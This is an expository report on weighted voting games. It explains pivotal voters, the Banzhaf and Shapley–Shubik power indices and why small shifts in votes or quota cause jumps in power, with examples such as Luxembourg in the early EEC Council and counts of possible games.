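# Why a small change in votes can make a voter pivotal: threshold effects in weighted voting

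## What is a weighted voting game, and when is a voter pivotal?

A weighted voting game is a mathematical model of a yes-or-no decision in which some voters may have more votes than others. Each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes when its supporters' weights add up to at least a fixed number, the quota. The standard example is a company, where shareholders usually have as many votes as shares. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017), a survey of the field, lists the US Electoral College, the United Nations Security Council and the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund among the most studied voting bodies.

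Most of this research concerns voting power, a voter's ability to affect the outcome by voting. A voter with 30 per cent of the votes usually does not have 30 per cent of the power. Each voter casts all of its weight for a proposal or none of it, and that weight changes the result only when it raises the supporters' total from below the quota to the quota or above. Power therefore changes in steps as votes are transferred between voters.

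A weighted voting game is written [q; w1, ..., wn], where q is the quota and w1, ..., wn are the weights of the n voters. Suppose A holds 50 of a company's 100 shares, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and a resolution needs 51 votes. This is the game [51; 50, 49, 1], which Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, calls a famous example. A coalition is any set of voters, treated as the ones who vote yes. It wins if its total weight is at least q and loses otherwise. The three shareholders can form eight coalitions, including the empty one, and three of these win: A with B (99 votes), A with C (51) and all three together (100). B and C together have 50 votes, one less than the quota.

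In the basic model nobody abstains. The quota is normally more than half the total weight, since otherwise two separate groups of voters could both win, one for a proposal and one for its opposite.

Some voting rules are weighted voting games even though they never mention weights. The Security Council passes a measure with nine yes votes out of fifteen, as long as none of the five permanent members votes no. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, writes this as a game with a quota of 39, seven votes for each permanent member and one for each of the other ten. If one permanent member votes no, the others can reach only 38.

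Other rules cannot be expressed as weights and a quota. An amendment to Canada's constitution needs the consent of at least seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population between them. *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, contains a short proof that no list of weights can reproduce this rule. The proof starts with two groups of seven provinces that both qualify, one with Quebec in it and the other with Ontario. The first group then trades Prince Edward Island and Newfoundland for Ontario. This leaves the first group with six provinces and the second with eight, but those eight hold only 37 per cent of the population on 1961 census figures, so neither group qualifies any longer. But a trade cannot change the combined weight of the two groups, so in a weighted voting game at least one of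 them would still reach the quota.

### Pivotal voters, veto holders, dictators and dummies

A voter is pivotal to a losing coalition if the coalition would win with that voter added. In the company above, A is pivotal to three coalitions: B alone, C alone, and B with C. B and C are each pivotal only to the coalition of A alone. C's single share raises A's total from 50 votes to 51, which is enough to win, so C is pivotal as often as B, which has 49 shares. When weights are whole numbers, a voter of weight w is pivotal to exactly those coalitions of the other voters whose total weight is from q − w to q − 1.

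A veto holder is a voter without whom no coalition can win. A has a veto because B and C together fall short of the quota, but A cannot pass anything alone. A dictator can pass or block any proposal alone, so the winning coalitions are exactly those that contain the dictator. With a quota above half the total weight, a voter is a dictator when their weight reaches the quota, as in [3; 3, 1, 1]. A casting vote can turn a veto holder into a dictator. In an example from the HKUST notes, the first voter in [3; 2, 1, 1] has a veto, and letting that voter break a 2–2 tie effectively changes the game to [3; 3, 1, 1]. The same would happen in the company if A chaired the meeting and could settle a 50–50 split.

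A dummy is a voter who is pivotal to no coalition. If one voter is a dictator, all the others are dummies, but a game can also have dummies without a dictator. Weber gives the example [51; 30, 30, 30, 10]. Any two of the three large holders have 60 votes and win without the fourth voter. One large holder and the fourth voter have only 40 votes and lose, so the fourth voter can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

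In Weber's other case, [51; 45, 45, 10], no voter can win alone, but any two can win together, with either 90 votes or 55. The voter with 10 votes is therefore in the same position as the two with 45. The quota and the 10-vote holding are the same in both games, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the other 90 votes are divided into blocks.

Weber was thinking of legislatures in which each member's votes are proportional to the population of a district. In the first game, such a scheme leaves a tenth of the population without effective representation. US courts had generally ruled against such arrangements and required new weights. Both patterns can occur in one chamber. The HKUST notes describe a Canadian parliament of Pierre Trudeau's time with 109 Liberals, 107 Tories, 31 New Democrats and 17 others. Any two of the three leading parties had a majority, so the New Democrats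 had as much power as the Liberals. The 17 others were dummies, even if they voted as a bloc.

### Three indices of power

A power index assigns each voter a number based on how often that voter is pivotal. The absolute Banzhaf index is the proportion of the other voters' coalitions to which a voter is pivotal. Since n − 1 other voters can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, the formula for voter i is:

absolute Banzhaf index of i = (number of coalitions to which i is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

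These numbers do not usually add up to one. The normalised Banzhaf index rescales them so that they do:

normalised Banzhaf index of i = (absolute Banzhaf index of i) / (sum of the absolute Banzhaf indices of all voters)

For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time. In every order exactly one voter brings the total up to the quota, and the index is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which that voter is i. An equivalent formula adds up a term for each coalition S to which i is pivotal, where s is the number of voters in S:

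Shapley–Shubik index of i = sum of s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The members of S can come before i in s! different orders, and the remaining voters can follow i in (n − s − 1)! orders.

For each shareholder in [51; 50, 49, 1], the other two can form four coalitions, counting the empty one. A is pivotal to three of these, and B and C to one each, so the absolute Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing by their sum, 5/4, gives normalised indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Computing the Shapley–Shubik index requires listing the six orders in which the shareholders can join a coalition.

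| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The power indices differ in how far ahead they put A, but on all of them B, with 49 shares, has the same power as C, with one share.

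### Equally likely coalitions and equally likely orders

The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter is pivotal when every coalition of the others is equally likely, as if each of them tossed a fair coin to vote yes or no. Napel explains that, under the same assumption, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half this index. A therefore gets the outcome it votes for 7/8 of the time, and B and C each do 5/8 of the time. A dummy still gets the outcome it votes for half the time, by luck.

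The Shapley–Shubik index is also a probability, but here all the orders in which voters can join a coalition are equally likely. Napel interprets the order as a ranking by enthusiasm for a proposal, with the keenest supporters first. The pivotal voter is then the least keen of those whose votes the proposal needs, and so is best placed to ask for concessions.

The HKUST notes also express both models in the same terms. Suppose that every voter supports a proposal with the same probability p, independently of the others once p is fixed. A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². B is pivotal when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). Setting p at 1/2 gives 3/4 and 1/4, the absolute Banzhaf indices. If p instead varies between proposals, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average probabilities are 2/3 and 1/6, the Shapley–Shubik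 indices. The second model suits voters who share some standards of judgment, so that some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone.

Theorists disagree about which model is better. Weber favours the Shapley–Shubik index because, in a broad family that includes both it and the Banzhaf index, it is the only one for which the voters' probabilities of being pivotal always add up to one. He objects to normalising the Banzhaf index because this means adding probabilities that, in his view, each rest on a separate view of how coalitions form. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, object that the common p behind the Shapley–Shubik index makes voters behave like clones of one another, which assumes something about their opinions beyond the voting rule itself.

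### Where the indices came from

Felsenthal and Machover trace the Banzhaf index to a 1946 paper that predates Banzhaf's own work. Its author was Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who had studied mathematics and was interested in how the new United Nations might vote. Penrose defined power as the amount by which a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This is half the absolute Banzhaf index, and in 1952 he doubled his measure, which made the two equal. Few people noticed his work, and his name hardly appears in the mainstream literature before the late 1990s.

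The second index came from game theory. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) took Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for the value of a cooperative game to each player and applied it to voting. They wanted a way to find biases in a voting system that its designers had neither intended nor suspected.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently developed Penrose's approach in 1965, shortly after the US Supreme Court had ruled that citizens' votes should count as equally as possible. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome and compared legislators by the ratio of their counts. At first he said he was assuming nothing about how likely each combination was. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, however, Banzhaf (1968) assumed that all combinations are equally likely a priori and defined a voter's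 power as the fraction of them in which that voter can change the outcome. He admitted that such combinations are few, but replied that a rope's strength also depends on its breaking point. Later users introduced the normalised index.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that these separate beginnings led to confusion between two ideas of power. Penrose and Banzhaf meant influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik meant something closer to a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners. The normalised Banzhaf index looks like a share of a prize, but the total it divides is not fixed. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter has an absolute index of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth voter is given a vote, the game becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], and the first voter's absolute index rises to 3/8 while the normalised index falls to 1/4. The first voter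 is pivotal more often than before, and has a smaller share only because the total has doubled. The Shapley–Shubik index has a related limitation, since it gives each member of a committee of n equal members 1/n whether the committee decides by majority or requires unanimity.

### Different weights, same game

In all three formulas, the weights matter only because they determine which coalitions win. Two games with the same winning coalitions therefore have the same values on all three indices, however different their weights. Napel's example is a council whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can win, so [50; 49, 48, 2], [2; 1, 1, 1] and Weber's [51; 45, 45, 10] all describe the council equally well. Similarly, the company [51; 50, 49, 1] has the same winning coalitions as [3; 2, 1, 1].

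The HKUST notes include two games with four voters each, [51; 40, 30, 20, 10] and [51; 30, 25, 25, 20]. In both games, the first voter wins with either the second or the third but not with the fourth alone, and the other three voters can win together without the first. The absolute Banzhaf indices are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 in each game, and the normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are both 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. The fourth voter therefore has the same power in both games, even though it has 10 votes in the first and 20 in the second.

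## Why does one more vote usually change nothing and sometimes change everything?

Let w(S) be the total weight of a coalition S, and wᵢ the weight of a voter i outside it. S loses alone if w(S) is less than the quota q, and it wins with i if w(S) + wᵢ is at least q. Voter i is therefore pivotal to S exactly when:

q − wᵢ ≤ w(S) < q

This range of totals is the voter's pivotal window. The window is as wide as the voter's weight. Every voter's window ends just below the quota, so the window of a voter with more votes starts lower. The absolute Banzhaf index is the fraction of the other voters' coalitions whose totals lie in the window. The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that, when all voters are put in a random order, the combined weight of those ahead of the voter lies in the window. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan, 2016)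 defines the index this way.

In the company [51; 50, 49, 1], B's window runs from 2 to 50, while C's contains only 50. The coalitions B could join have totals of 0, 1, 50 and 51, and those C could join have totals of 0, 49, 50 and 99. Each window contains one coalition, A alone with 50 shares. The rest of B's window, from 2 to 49, is empty, so B's 48 extra shares give it no more power than C has.

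Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) prove a general version of this comparison in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*. Two voters' Shapley–Shubik indices differ only if the remaining voters can form a coalition that the larger voter could bring up to the quota q but the smaller voter could not. The coalition's total must therefore be at least q minus the larger weight but less than q minus the smaller weight. For B and C, that means a total from 2 to 49. A, the only remaining voter, can contribute 0 or 50, so B and C have equal indices.

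### The size of a jump

If voter i receives one more vote and nothing else changes, the bottom edge of its window falls from q − wᵢ to q − wᵢ − 1. The totals of the other voters' coalitions don't change, because i is not in them. If any of those coalitions totals exactly q − wᵢ − 1, it is now inside the window and i becomes pivotal to it. Otherwise, i's power stays the same.

Let Nᵢ(t) be the number of coalitions of the other voters with total weight t. When the weights are whole numbers, Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, count the coalitions to which i is pivotal by adding up these numbers across the window:

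absolute Banzhaf index of i = [Nᵢ(q − wᵢ) + ... + Nᵢ(q − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

One more vote adds one more term to the sum, so the index rises by:

Nᵢ(q − wᵢ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

One more vote usually changes nothing when there are few voters and many votes. With three shareholders and 100 shares, a coalition could have any total from 0 to 100, but the two other shareholders can form only four coalitions. Moving the edge of the range in which a shareholder is pivotal by one share therefore usually passes a total that no coalition has. Each additional voter doubles the number of coalitions and halves how much each one can add to a voter's power, so jumps in power tend to become smaller and more frequent. On the absolute Banzhaf index, one coalition adds 1/4 with three voters and 1/32 with six.

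The Shapley–Shubik index jumps at the same points, but by a different amount. Every coalition that enters the window adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where s is the number of voters in the coalition and n is the total number of voters. With four voters, a new coalition of one or two others adds 1/12, while the empty coalition or a coalition of all three others adds 1/4. Each of these coalitions adds 1/8 to the absolute Banzhaf index.

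Even when stakes can take any value, not just whole numbers, a voter's power stays the same as its stake grows, then jumps when the stake becomes large enough to bring another losing coalition up to the quota.

### Why the other voters' power changes too

A coalition's slack is the distance between its total weight and the quota. An extra vote for i raises the total of every coalition that contains i. If one of these, T, was a single vote short, it now wins. Every member of T is then pivotal to the rest of T, since T has exactly the quota and would fall short without any one of them. Before the change, every voter outside T was pivotal to it, because any of them could have supplied the missing vote. Now none of them is, because T already wins.

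If every voter has at least one vote, each coalition that starts to win in this way raises the absolute Banzhaf index of each member by 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ and lowers that of each outsider by the same amount. If several coalitions flip at once, a voter's gains and losses can cancel. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the members' total gain equals the outsiders' total loss, since the indices always sum to one.

Suppose the company above issues one new share to B, which gives [51; 50, 50, 1]. B and C together now have 51 votes instead of 50, which is enough to win. B and C are each pivotal in two coalitions instead of one, and A is pivotal in two instead of three, so all three have an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/2. C's index has doubled and A has lost its veto, although neither gained or lost a share.

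More often, one voter gains votes that another loses. When j transfers a vote to i, coalitions that contain i but not j gain a vote, and those that contain j but not i lose one. All other coalitions keep their totals. If votes are whole numbers, the transfer changes which coalitions win only if a coalition with i but not j was one vote short of the quota, or a coalition with j but not i had exactly the quota.

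### From 51 shares to 49

In [51; 51, 48, 1], A is the majority shareholder and has exactly the 51 votes needed to win alone. If A sells one share to B, the result is the familiar company [51; 50, 49, 1], where A has a veto but cannot win alone.

A then sells a share to C. B and C together reach 51 and can win without A, so A loses its veto too. Any two of the three shareholders now have a majority.

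| Shares of A, B, C | Coalitions to which A is pivotal | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51, 48, 1 | all four | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 50, 49, 1 | B; C; B with C | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 49, 49, 2 | B; C | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

As A's holding falls from 51 shares to 49, A loses one coalition at each end of its window. At 51 shares, the window runs from 0 to 50. At 50, it starts at 1, which excludes the empty coalition. At 49, it still ends at 50, but B and C together now have 51 shares, so their coalition is above it.

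Selling two shares has reduced A's power by two thirds on the Shapley–Shubik index. If A keeps selling to C one share at a time, the next 47 sales don't change its power, because any two shareholders can still win, even at [51; 2, 49, 49]. The 50th sale leaves A and B with only 50 votes between them, and A's index falls to 1/6. The 51st makes C a dictator and leaves A with no power.

If shares are divisible, the smallest holding in a company like this can be arbitrarily small. Kurz, Napel and Nohn (2013), in *The nucleolus of large majority games*, consider two voters who each hold the same share, just below half, and a third who holds the tiny remainder ε. They measure power with the nucleolus, which divides a prize to keep the most dissatisfied coalitions as little dissatisfied as possible. It gives each voter 1/3 of the prize for every ε between 0 and one half.

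### When the quota changes

Lowering the quota by one shifts every window down by one without making it wider. Voter i becomes pivotal to the coalitions with a total of q − wᵢ − 1, which enter at the bottom. It stops being pivotal to those with a total of q − 1, which now win without it. The absolute Banzhaf index therefore changes by:

[Nᵢ(q − wᵢ − 1) − Nᵢ(q − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Shapley–Shubik index again counts each of these coalitions as s!(n − s − 1)!/n! instead of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering the quota, unlike giving i an extra vote, can reduce i's power, because it can move coalitions out of the window as well as into it.

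*De Facto Control* (2017), an article on the law of corporate nationality, models a meeting of five stockholders with 50, 25, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of the votes. A resolution may need 51 per cent or, under a two-thirds rule, 67. At a quota of 51, the largest holder can win with any one of the others, who cannot win without it. Its absolute Banzhaf index is 15/16 and each of the others has 1/16, so the holder of 5 per cent has as much power as the holder of 25. At 67, the indices are 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 0, which makes the holder of 5 per cent a dummy, a voter who can never change the result.

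As the quota increases, the smallest stockholder's power rises and falls rather than steadily declining, because its five-point window passes over occupied and empty stretches in turn.

| Quota (per cent) | Coalitions the 5 per cent holder can complete | Its absolute Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | 50 alone | 1/16 |
| 56–60 | none | 0 |
| 61–65 | 50 with either 10 | 1/8 |
| 66–70 | none | 0 |
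| 71–75 | 50 with both 10s | 1/16 |
| 76–80 | 50 with 25 | 1/16 |
| 81–85 | none | 0 |
| 86–90 | 50 and 25 with either 10 | 1/8 |
| 91–95 | none | 0 |
| 96–100 | all four others | 1/16 |

Filmus and his co-authors warn that in an arbitrary game, a tiny change in the quota can sharply change the Shapley–Shubik indices. This makes the quota a possible tool for manipulation. In *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues study how much a central authority could alter a voter's power by changing only the quota.

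Parties with nearly equal weights can have very unequal power. Suppose five parties have 21, 20, 20, 20 and 19 seats. At a quota of 59, any three parties win and no two do, so all five have the same power, an absolute Banzhaf index of 3/8. If the quota rises by one seat to 60, the three coalitions made up of the smallest party and two 20-seat parties fall one seat short. Because these coalitions all include the smallest party and exclude the largest, the smallest party's index falls to 3/16 and the largest party's rises to 9/16, three times as much.

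Oren and his co-authors study this effect in elections where m voters choose at random among n parties, so that each party gets about m/n votes. Coalitions of k parties then have totals close to k times m/n, with gaps between these totals. If the quota is in a gap, well away from any multiple of m/n, and there are many more voters than parties, all the Shapley–Shubik indices are very likely to be exactly 1/n. If the quota is at a small multiple of m/n, the weakest party's expected index is only about half that.

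The disparity mostly disappears when the quota is near half of all votes and there are many parties. The vote totals of coalitions of the relevant size then vary much more than the parties' individual votes do, so few coalitions fall in the narrow range where adding a large party would reach the quota but adding a small one would not.

### A stake that stays at 14 per cent

A voter's power can also change while its weight and the quota stay the same. *Approximating Power by Weights* (Kurz, 2018) describes a company whose three major shareholders, A, B and C, own 35, 34 and 17 per cent. Small shareholders own the remaining 14 per cent, and we assume that they vote as a single bloc, D. A proposal needs more than 50 per cent to pass.

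Any two of the major shareholders have a majority together, but none of them has one with only D. The normalised Banzhaf index is therefore 1/3 for each major shareholder and 0 for D. But B and C together hold only 51 per cent, and A and D hold the other 49, so any shares that C sells to A move from the first coalition to the second.

| Stakes of A, B, C, D | B with C | A with D | Normalised Banzhaf |
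|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 34, 17, 14 | 51, wins | 49, loses | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 36, 34, 16, 14 | 50, loses | 50, loses | 5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 |
| 36.5, 34, 15.5, 14 | 49.5, loses | 50.5, wins | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

The Shapley–Shubik indices are the same as the normalised Banzhaf indices in all three rows. After C sells one point, B and C together tie with A and D, so neither pair wins. B and C now need either A or D to join them. When C sells slightly more, A and D together have a majority, so A can win with any one of the others. B, C and D can beat A only by all voting together.

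These two coalitions were the closest in the company to the 50 per cent line, each one point away. The next closest were A with C, at 52 per cent, and B with D, at 48. A sale from C to A does not change either of those totals, because A and C are either both in the coalition or both outside it. Only the two coalitions closest to the line switch between winning and losing. Each switch raises the absolute Banzhaf indices of A and D by 1/8 and lowers those of B and C by 1/8.

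D's 14 per cent is decisive when the shareholders it joins hold more than 36 per cent and no more than 50. At first A holds 35 per cent, which is too little, and B and C together hold 51, which is already a majority without D. When C sells one point to A, B and C fall to 50 per cent and need D to win. If C sells any more to A, A rises above 36 per cent and can win with D's support. D has become pivotal in both combinations although its own stake has not changed.

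B's stake has not changed either, but its power has halved from 1/3 to 1/6. It has lost exactly as much power as C, which sold 1.5 points. If D, rather than A, had bought that stake from C, the same two coalitions would have flipped, and all four shareholders would have the indices they have now.

The assumption that D votes as a bloc makes no difference in the original company, where small shareholders have no power however they vote. It matters after the first sale, because B and C then have exactly 50 per cent and a single small shareholder could give them a majority.

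### Luxembourg's one vote

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) calls Luxembourg between 1958 and 1972 probably the most famous example of a dummy, a voter with votes but no influence. Luxembourg was one of the six founding members of the European Economic Community (EEC), whose governments took decisions together in a Council. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision on a proposal from the European Commission, the community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes, which makes the game [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

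Luxembourg's window contained only the number 11, so it could be pivotal only if a coalition of other countries had exactly 11 votes. But each of the other countries had an even number of votes, so every coalition of them had an even total, and Luxembourg could never be pivotal.

The whole distribution of totals comes from multiplying out one factor for each of the other countries:

(1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)² = 1 + 2x² + 4x⁴ + 6x⁶ + 6x⁸ + 6x¹⁰ + 4x¹² + 2x¹⁴ + x¹⁶

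In each factor, the 1 stands for the country staying out of the coalition, and the power of x stands for it joining and adding its votes. The coefficient of xᵗ is then the number of coalitions with t votes in total. *Implementing generating functions to obtain power indices with coalition configuration* (2015) uses the same method for games in which voters also belong to groups, adding up the coefficients for totals from q − wᵢ to q − 1.

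Only even powers of x appear. With two votes, Luxembourg's window would have been 10 to 11, and it would have been pivotal to the 6 coalitions out of 32 that have 10 votes, each made up of two large countries and either Belgium or the Netherlands. Its absolute Banzhaf index would have risen from 0 to 3/16, the same as Belgium's and the Netherlands'. A third vote would have added no coalitions, and a fourth would have added the 6 with 8 votes.

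Lowering the quota to 11 would have had the same effect as giving Luxembourg a second vote. Luxembourg's window would then have contained only the number 10, and in both cases the same six coalitions, each including Luxembourg, would have started to win. Germany, France and Italy would each have gone from 10 pivotal coalitions to 12. Belgium and the Netherlands would have stayed at 6, because each belongs to three of the new winning coalitions and is outside the other three. Raising the quota to 13 would also have given Luxembourg some power, since four coalitions of the other countries had exactly 12 votes.

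The even numbers make Luxembourg an easy case. In general, a voter with one vote has power only if some coalition of the others has exactly q − 1 votes. Aziz and Paterson use this to show that computing Banzhaf indices is hard. They start from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, and build a game in which a one-vote player has power exactly when some of them do. Subset sum is NP-hard, so a method that solved it quickly in every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast general method. When the weights are moderate whole numbers, though, counting coalitions by their totals is quick, as it was for the Council.

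Luxembourg still had some power. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the twelve-vote rule applied alone only when the treaty required a Commission proposal, and that other weighted decisions also needed the support of four countries. Germany, France and Italy had twelve votes but were only three countries, so Luxembourg was pivotal to that coalition, one of 32 possible combinations of the other five members. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965.

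The same article considers what would have happened if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had first agreed on a position by majority and then cast their five votes together. The bloc's window would have run from 7 to 11, which includes the combined votes of any two large countries. Luxembourg could sometimes have decided how the bloc voted, and its absolute Banzhaf index would have been 3/16, the same as if it had held a second vote. The article's evidence for this common voting is the three countries' long history of cooperation, not records of how they voted in the Council. This suggests that Luxembourg may have had influence through its neighbours, but it was still a dummy on Commission proposals decided by weighted vote when each country voted independently.

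The weights changed when Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973. The later version of Article 148 in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gives Luxembourg 2 votes out of 58, with a quota of 41 for Commission proposals. Luxembourg could now turn a losing coalition into a winning one if the coalition had 39 or 40 votes. Five of the 256 coalitions of the other countries had exactly 40, so Luxembourg was no longer a dummy, although its share of the votes had fallen from 1/17 to 1/29.

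## How far can weights move before anything changes?

In the Council of 1958, Luxembourg could have held any weight from 0 to just under 2 without changing any country's power. Ranges like this are unavoidable. There are infinitely many ways to divide votes among n voters, but the voters can form only 2ⁿ coalitions. A voting rule only determines which of these coalitions win, so the number of different games is finite. The space of possible weights therefore divides into regions, each corresponding to one game. Every power index is constant within a region because it depends only on which coalitions win.

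### A triangle of vote shares

For three voters, A, B and C, the regions can be drawn on an equilateral triangle in which each point stands for one way of dividing the votes. A's share falls steadily from all the votes at A's corner to none on the opposite side, where B and C hold all the votes between them.

Suppose a proposal needs more than half the votes. The points where A has exactly half lie on a line midway between A's corner and the opposite side. Between this line and the corner, A has a majority and is a dictator. B and C have similar lines, and the three lines cut the triangle into four triangles of equal size. The three corner triangles are dictatorships and make up three quarters of the area. In the middle triangle, nobody has half the votes, so any two voters can pass a proposal together and all three have equal power.

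The vote split of the company [51; 50, 49, 1] lies on the line between A's corner and the middle triangle. The 47 sales that left A's power unchanged in the previous section all kept the split inside the middle triangle. Under simple majority, a veto like A's exists only when one voter has exactly half the votes, so the splits that produce it form a line, which has no area.

At a quota of two thirds, a voter needs two thirds of the votes to win alone, and two voters can win together if the third has no more than one third. The lines that matter are now those where a voter has one third or two thirds. There are six of them, and they cut the triangle into nine equal pieces:

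- In the three corner pieces, one voter is a dictator.
- In the three pieces at the middle of the sides, two voters each have more than a third. Both must agree, and the other voter is a dummy.
- In the other three pieces, one voter has between one and two thirds and the others each have less than one third. The largest voter has a veto and needs either of the others, as in [3; 2, 1, 1].

Each kind of game takes up a third of the area. The voters have equal power only at the centre point, where every pair has exactly two thirds of the votes.

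Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, derive formulas for these areas at every quota above one half. The formulas give the following percentages of the triangle:

| Quota | Dictator | One veto holder, who needs either of the others | Two voters who must agree | Any two voters win | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
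| 60% | 48 | 36 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 66⅔% | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 18.75 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 45 | 0 | 49 |

A company can therefore change regions without any shares changing hands. With stakes of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, any two shareholders have a simple majority. If the company raises its quota to 60 per cent, the two smaller shareholders fall short with a combined 55 per cent, so the largest gains a veto and its Shapley–Shubik index doubles from 1/3 to 2/3.

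### Boundaries with more voters

With more voters there are too many dimensions to draw, but the structure is similar. Mason and Parsley (2011), in *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting*, treat the quota as one more dimension alongside the weights. Each coalition then has a flat boundary where its total weight equals the quota, and it wins on one side and loses on the other.

These boundaries cut the space into convex regions, one for each game, so the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The regions are convex because a coalition that reaches the quota under two sets of weights also reaches it under their average, and one that falls short under both also falls short under the average. For example, the first section included two versions of the same game, [51; 40, 30, 20, 10] and [51; 30, 25, 25, 20]. The point halfway between them, [51; 35, 27.5,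 22.5, 15], must be the same game too.

If the weights stay fixed and the quota rises, coalitions stop winning in order of weight, lightest first. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, no two coalitions have the same total, so each whole-number quota from 1 to 7 gives a different game. These seven include every three-voter weighted game except the one in which any two voters can win but no single voter can.

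### How many games are there?

*On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (Kurz, 2011) counts all the weighted games with up to nine voters. The count allows any quota and includes games with dummies. Two games count as one if they differ only in which voter holds which position, so the three dictatorships in the triangle are a single game.

Many of these games have quotas of half the votes or less, which this report does not otherwise cover. Each is the dual of a game with a quota above half, meaning that a coalition wins in one game exactly when the voters outside it would lose in the other. For example, the dual of [3; 1, 1, 1], where all three voters must agree, is [1; 1, 1, 1], where any one voter can pass a proposal. A voter is pivotal equally often in a game and its dual, so the two games have the same power indices.

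With two voters and a majority quota, only two games are possible. Either one voter is a dictator or both must agree. The table gives the number of games for three to eight voters and the number of different sets of power indices those games produce.

| Voters | Weighted games, any quota | Weighted games, quota above half | Different sets of normalised Banzhaf indices | Different sets of Shapley–Shubik indices |
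|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 117 | 62 | 57 | 53 |
| 6 | 1,111 | 566 | 555 | 536 |
| 7 | 29,373 | 14,754 | 14,720 | 14,188 |
| 8 | 2,730,164 | 1,366,317 | 1,366,032 | 1,364,907 |

The last two columns come from *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (Kurz, 2020). With three voters, five games produce only four sets of indices because the voters have equal power both when any two can win and when all three must agree. With eight voters, nearly every game has its own set of indices.

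There are 14,754 different weighted games for seven voters with a majority quota. This number follows from *NPN-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Computer scientists call a weighted game a "threshold function", and the sequence counts a game and its dual once. Its value for seven voters is 14,755, which includes one rule whose result never depends on the votes, so the number of games is one lower. Boratyn and colleagues give 11,971, which cannot be right, because a game and its dual have the same indices, and 11,971 games could not produce 14,720 different sets of indices.

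Kurz found 993,061,482 weighted games of all kinds for nine voters. His program took eight days to count them, but only two minutes to count those for eight voters. In 2020 he wrote that the number for ten or more voters was unknown.

Only a few of these games can occur under simple majority without ties. A coalition then wins exactly when its opponents lose, so the game is its own dual. The number of self-dual games is twice the number of majority-quota games minus the number of all weighted games. That gives 2 games for three voters, and 3, 7, 21, 135 and 2,470 for four to eight voters.

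The three games for four voters are a dictatorship, a game with three equal voters and a dummy, and a game in which one strong voter can win with any one of the others. The possible vote shares now fill a tetrahedron instead of a triangle. Each dictator's corner takes up an eighth of the volume, so the four corners take up half. Three planes cut the rest into eight equal pieces, four for each of the other two games. On each plane, one pair of voters ties with the other pair. The company with stakes of 35, 34, 17 and 14 per cent started in a piece with a dummy. When C sold shares to A, the company crossed one of these planes into a piece where A was the strong voter.

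### How wide is a region?

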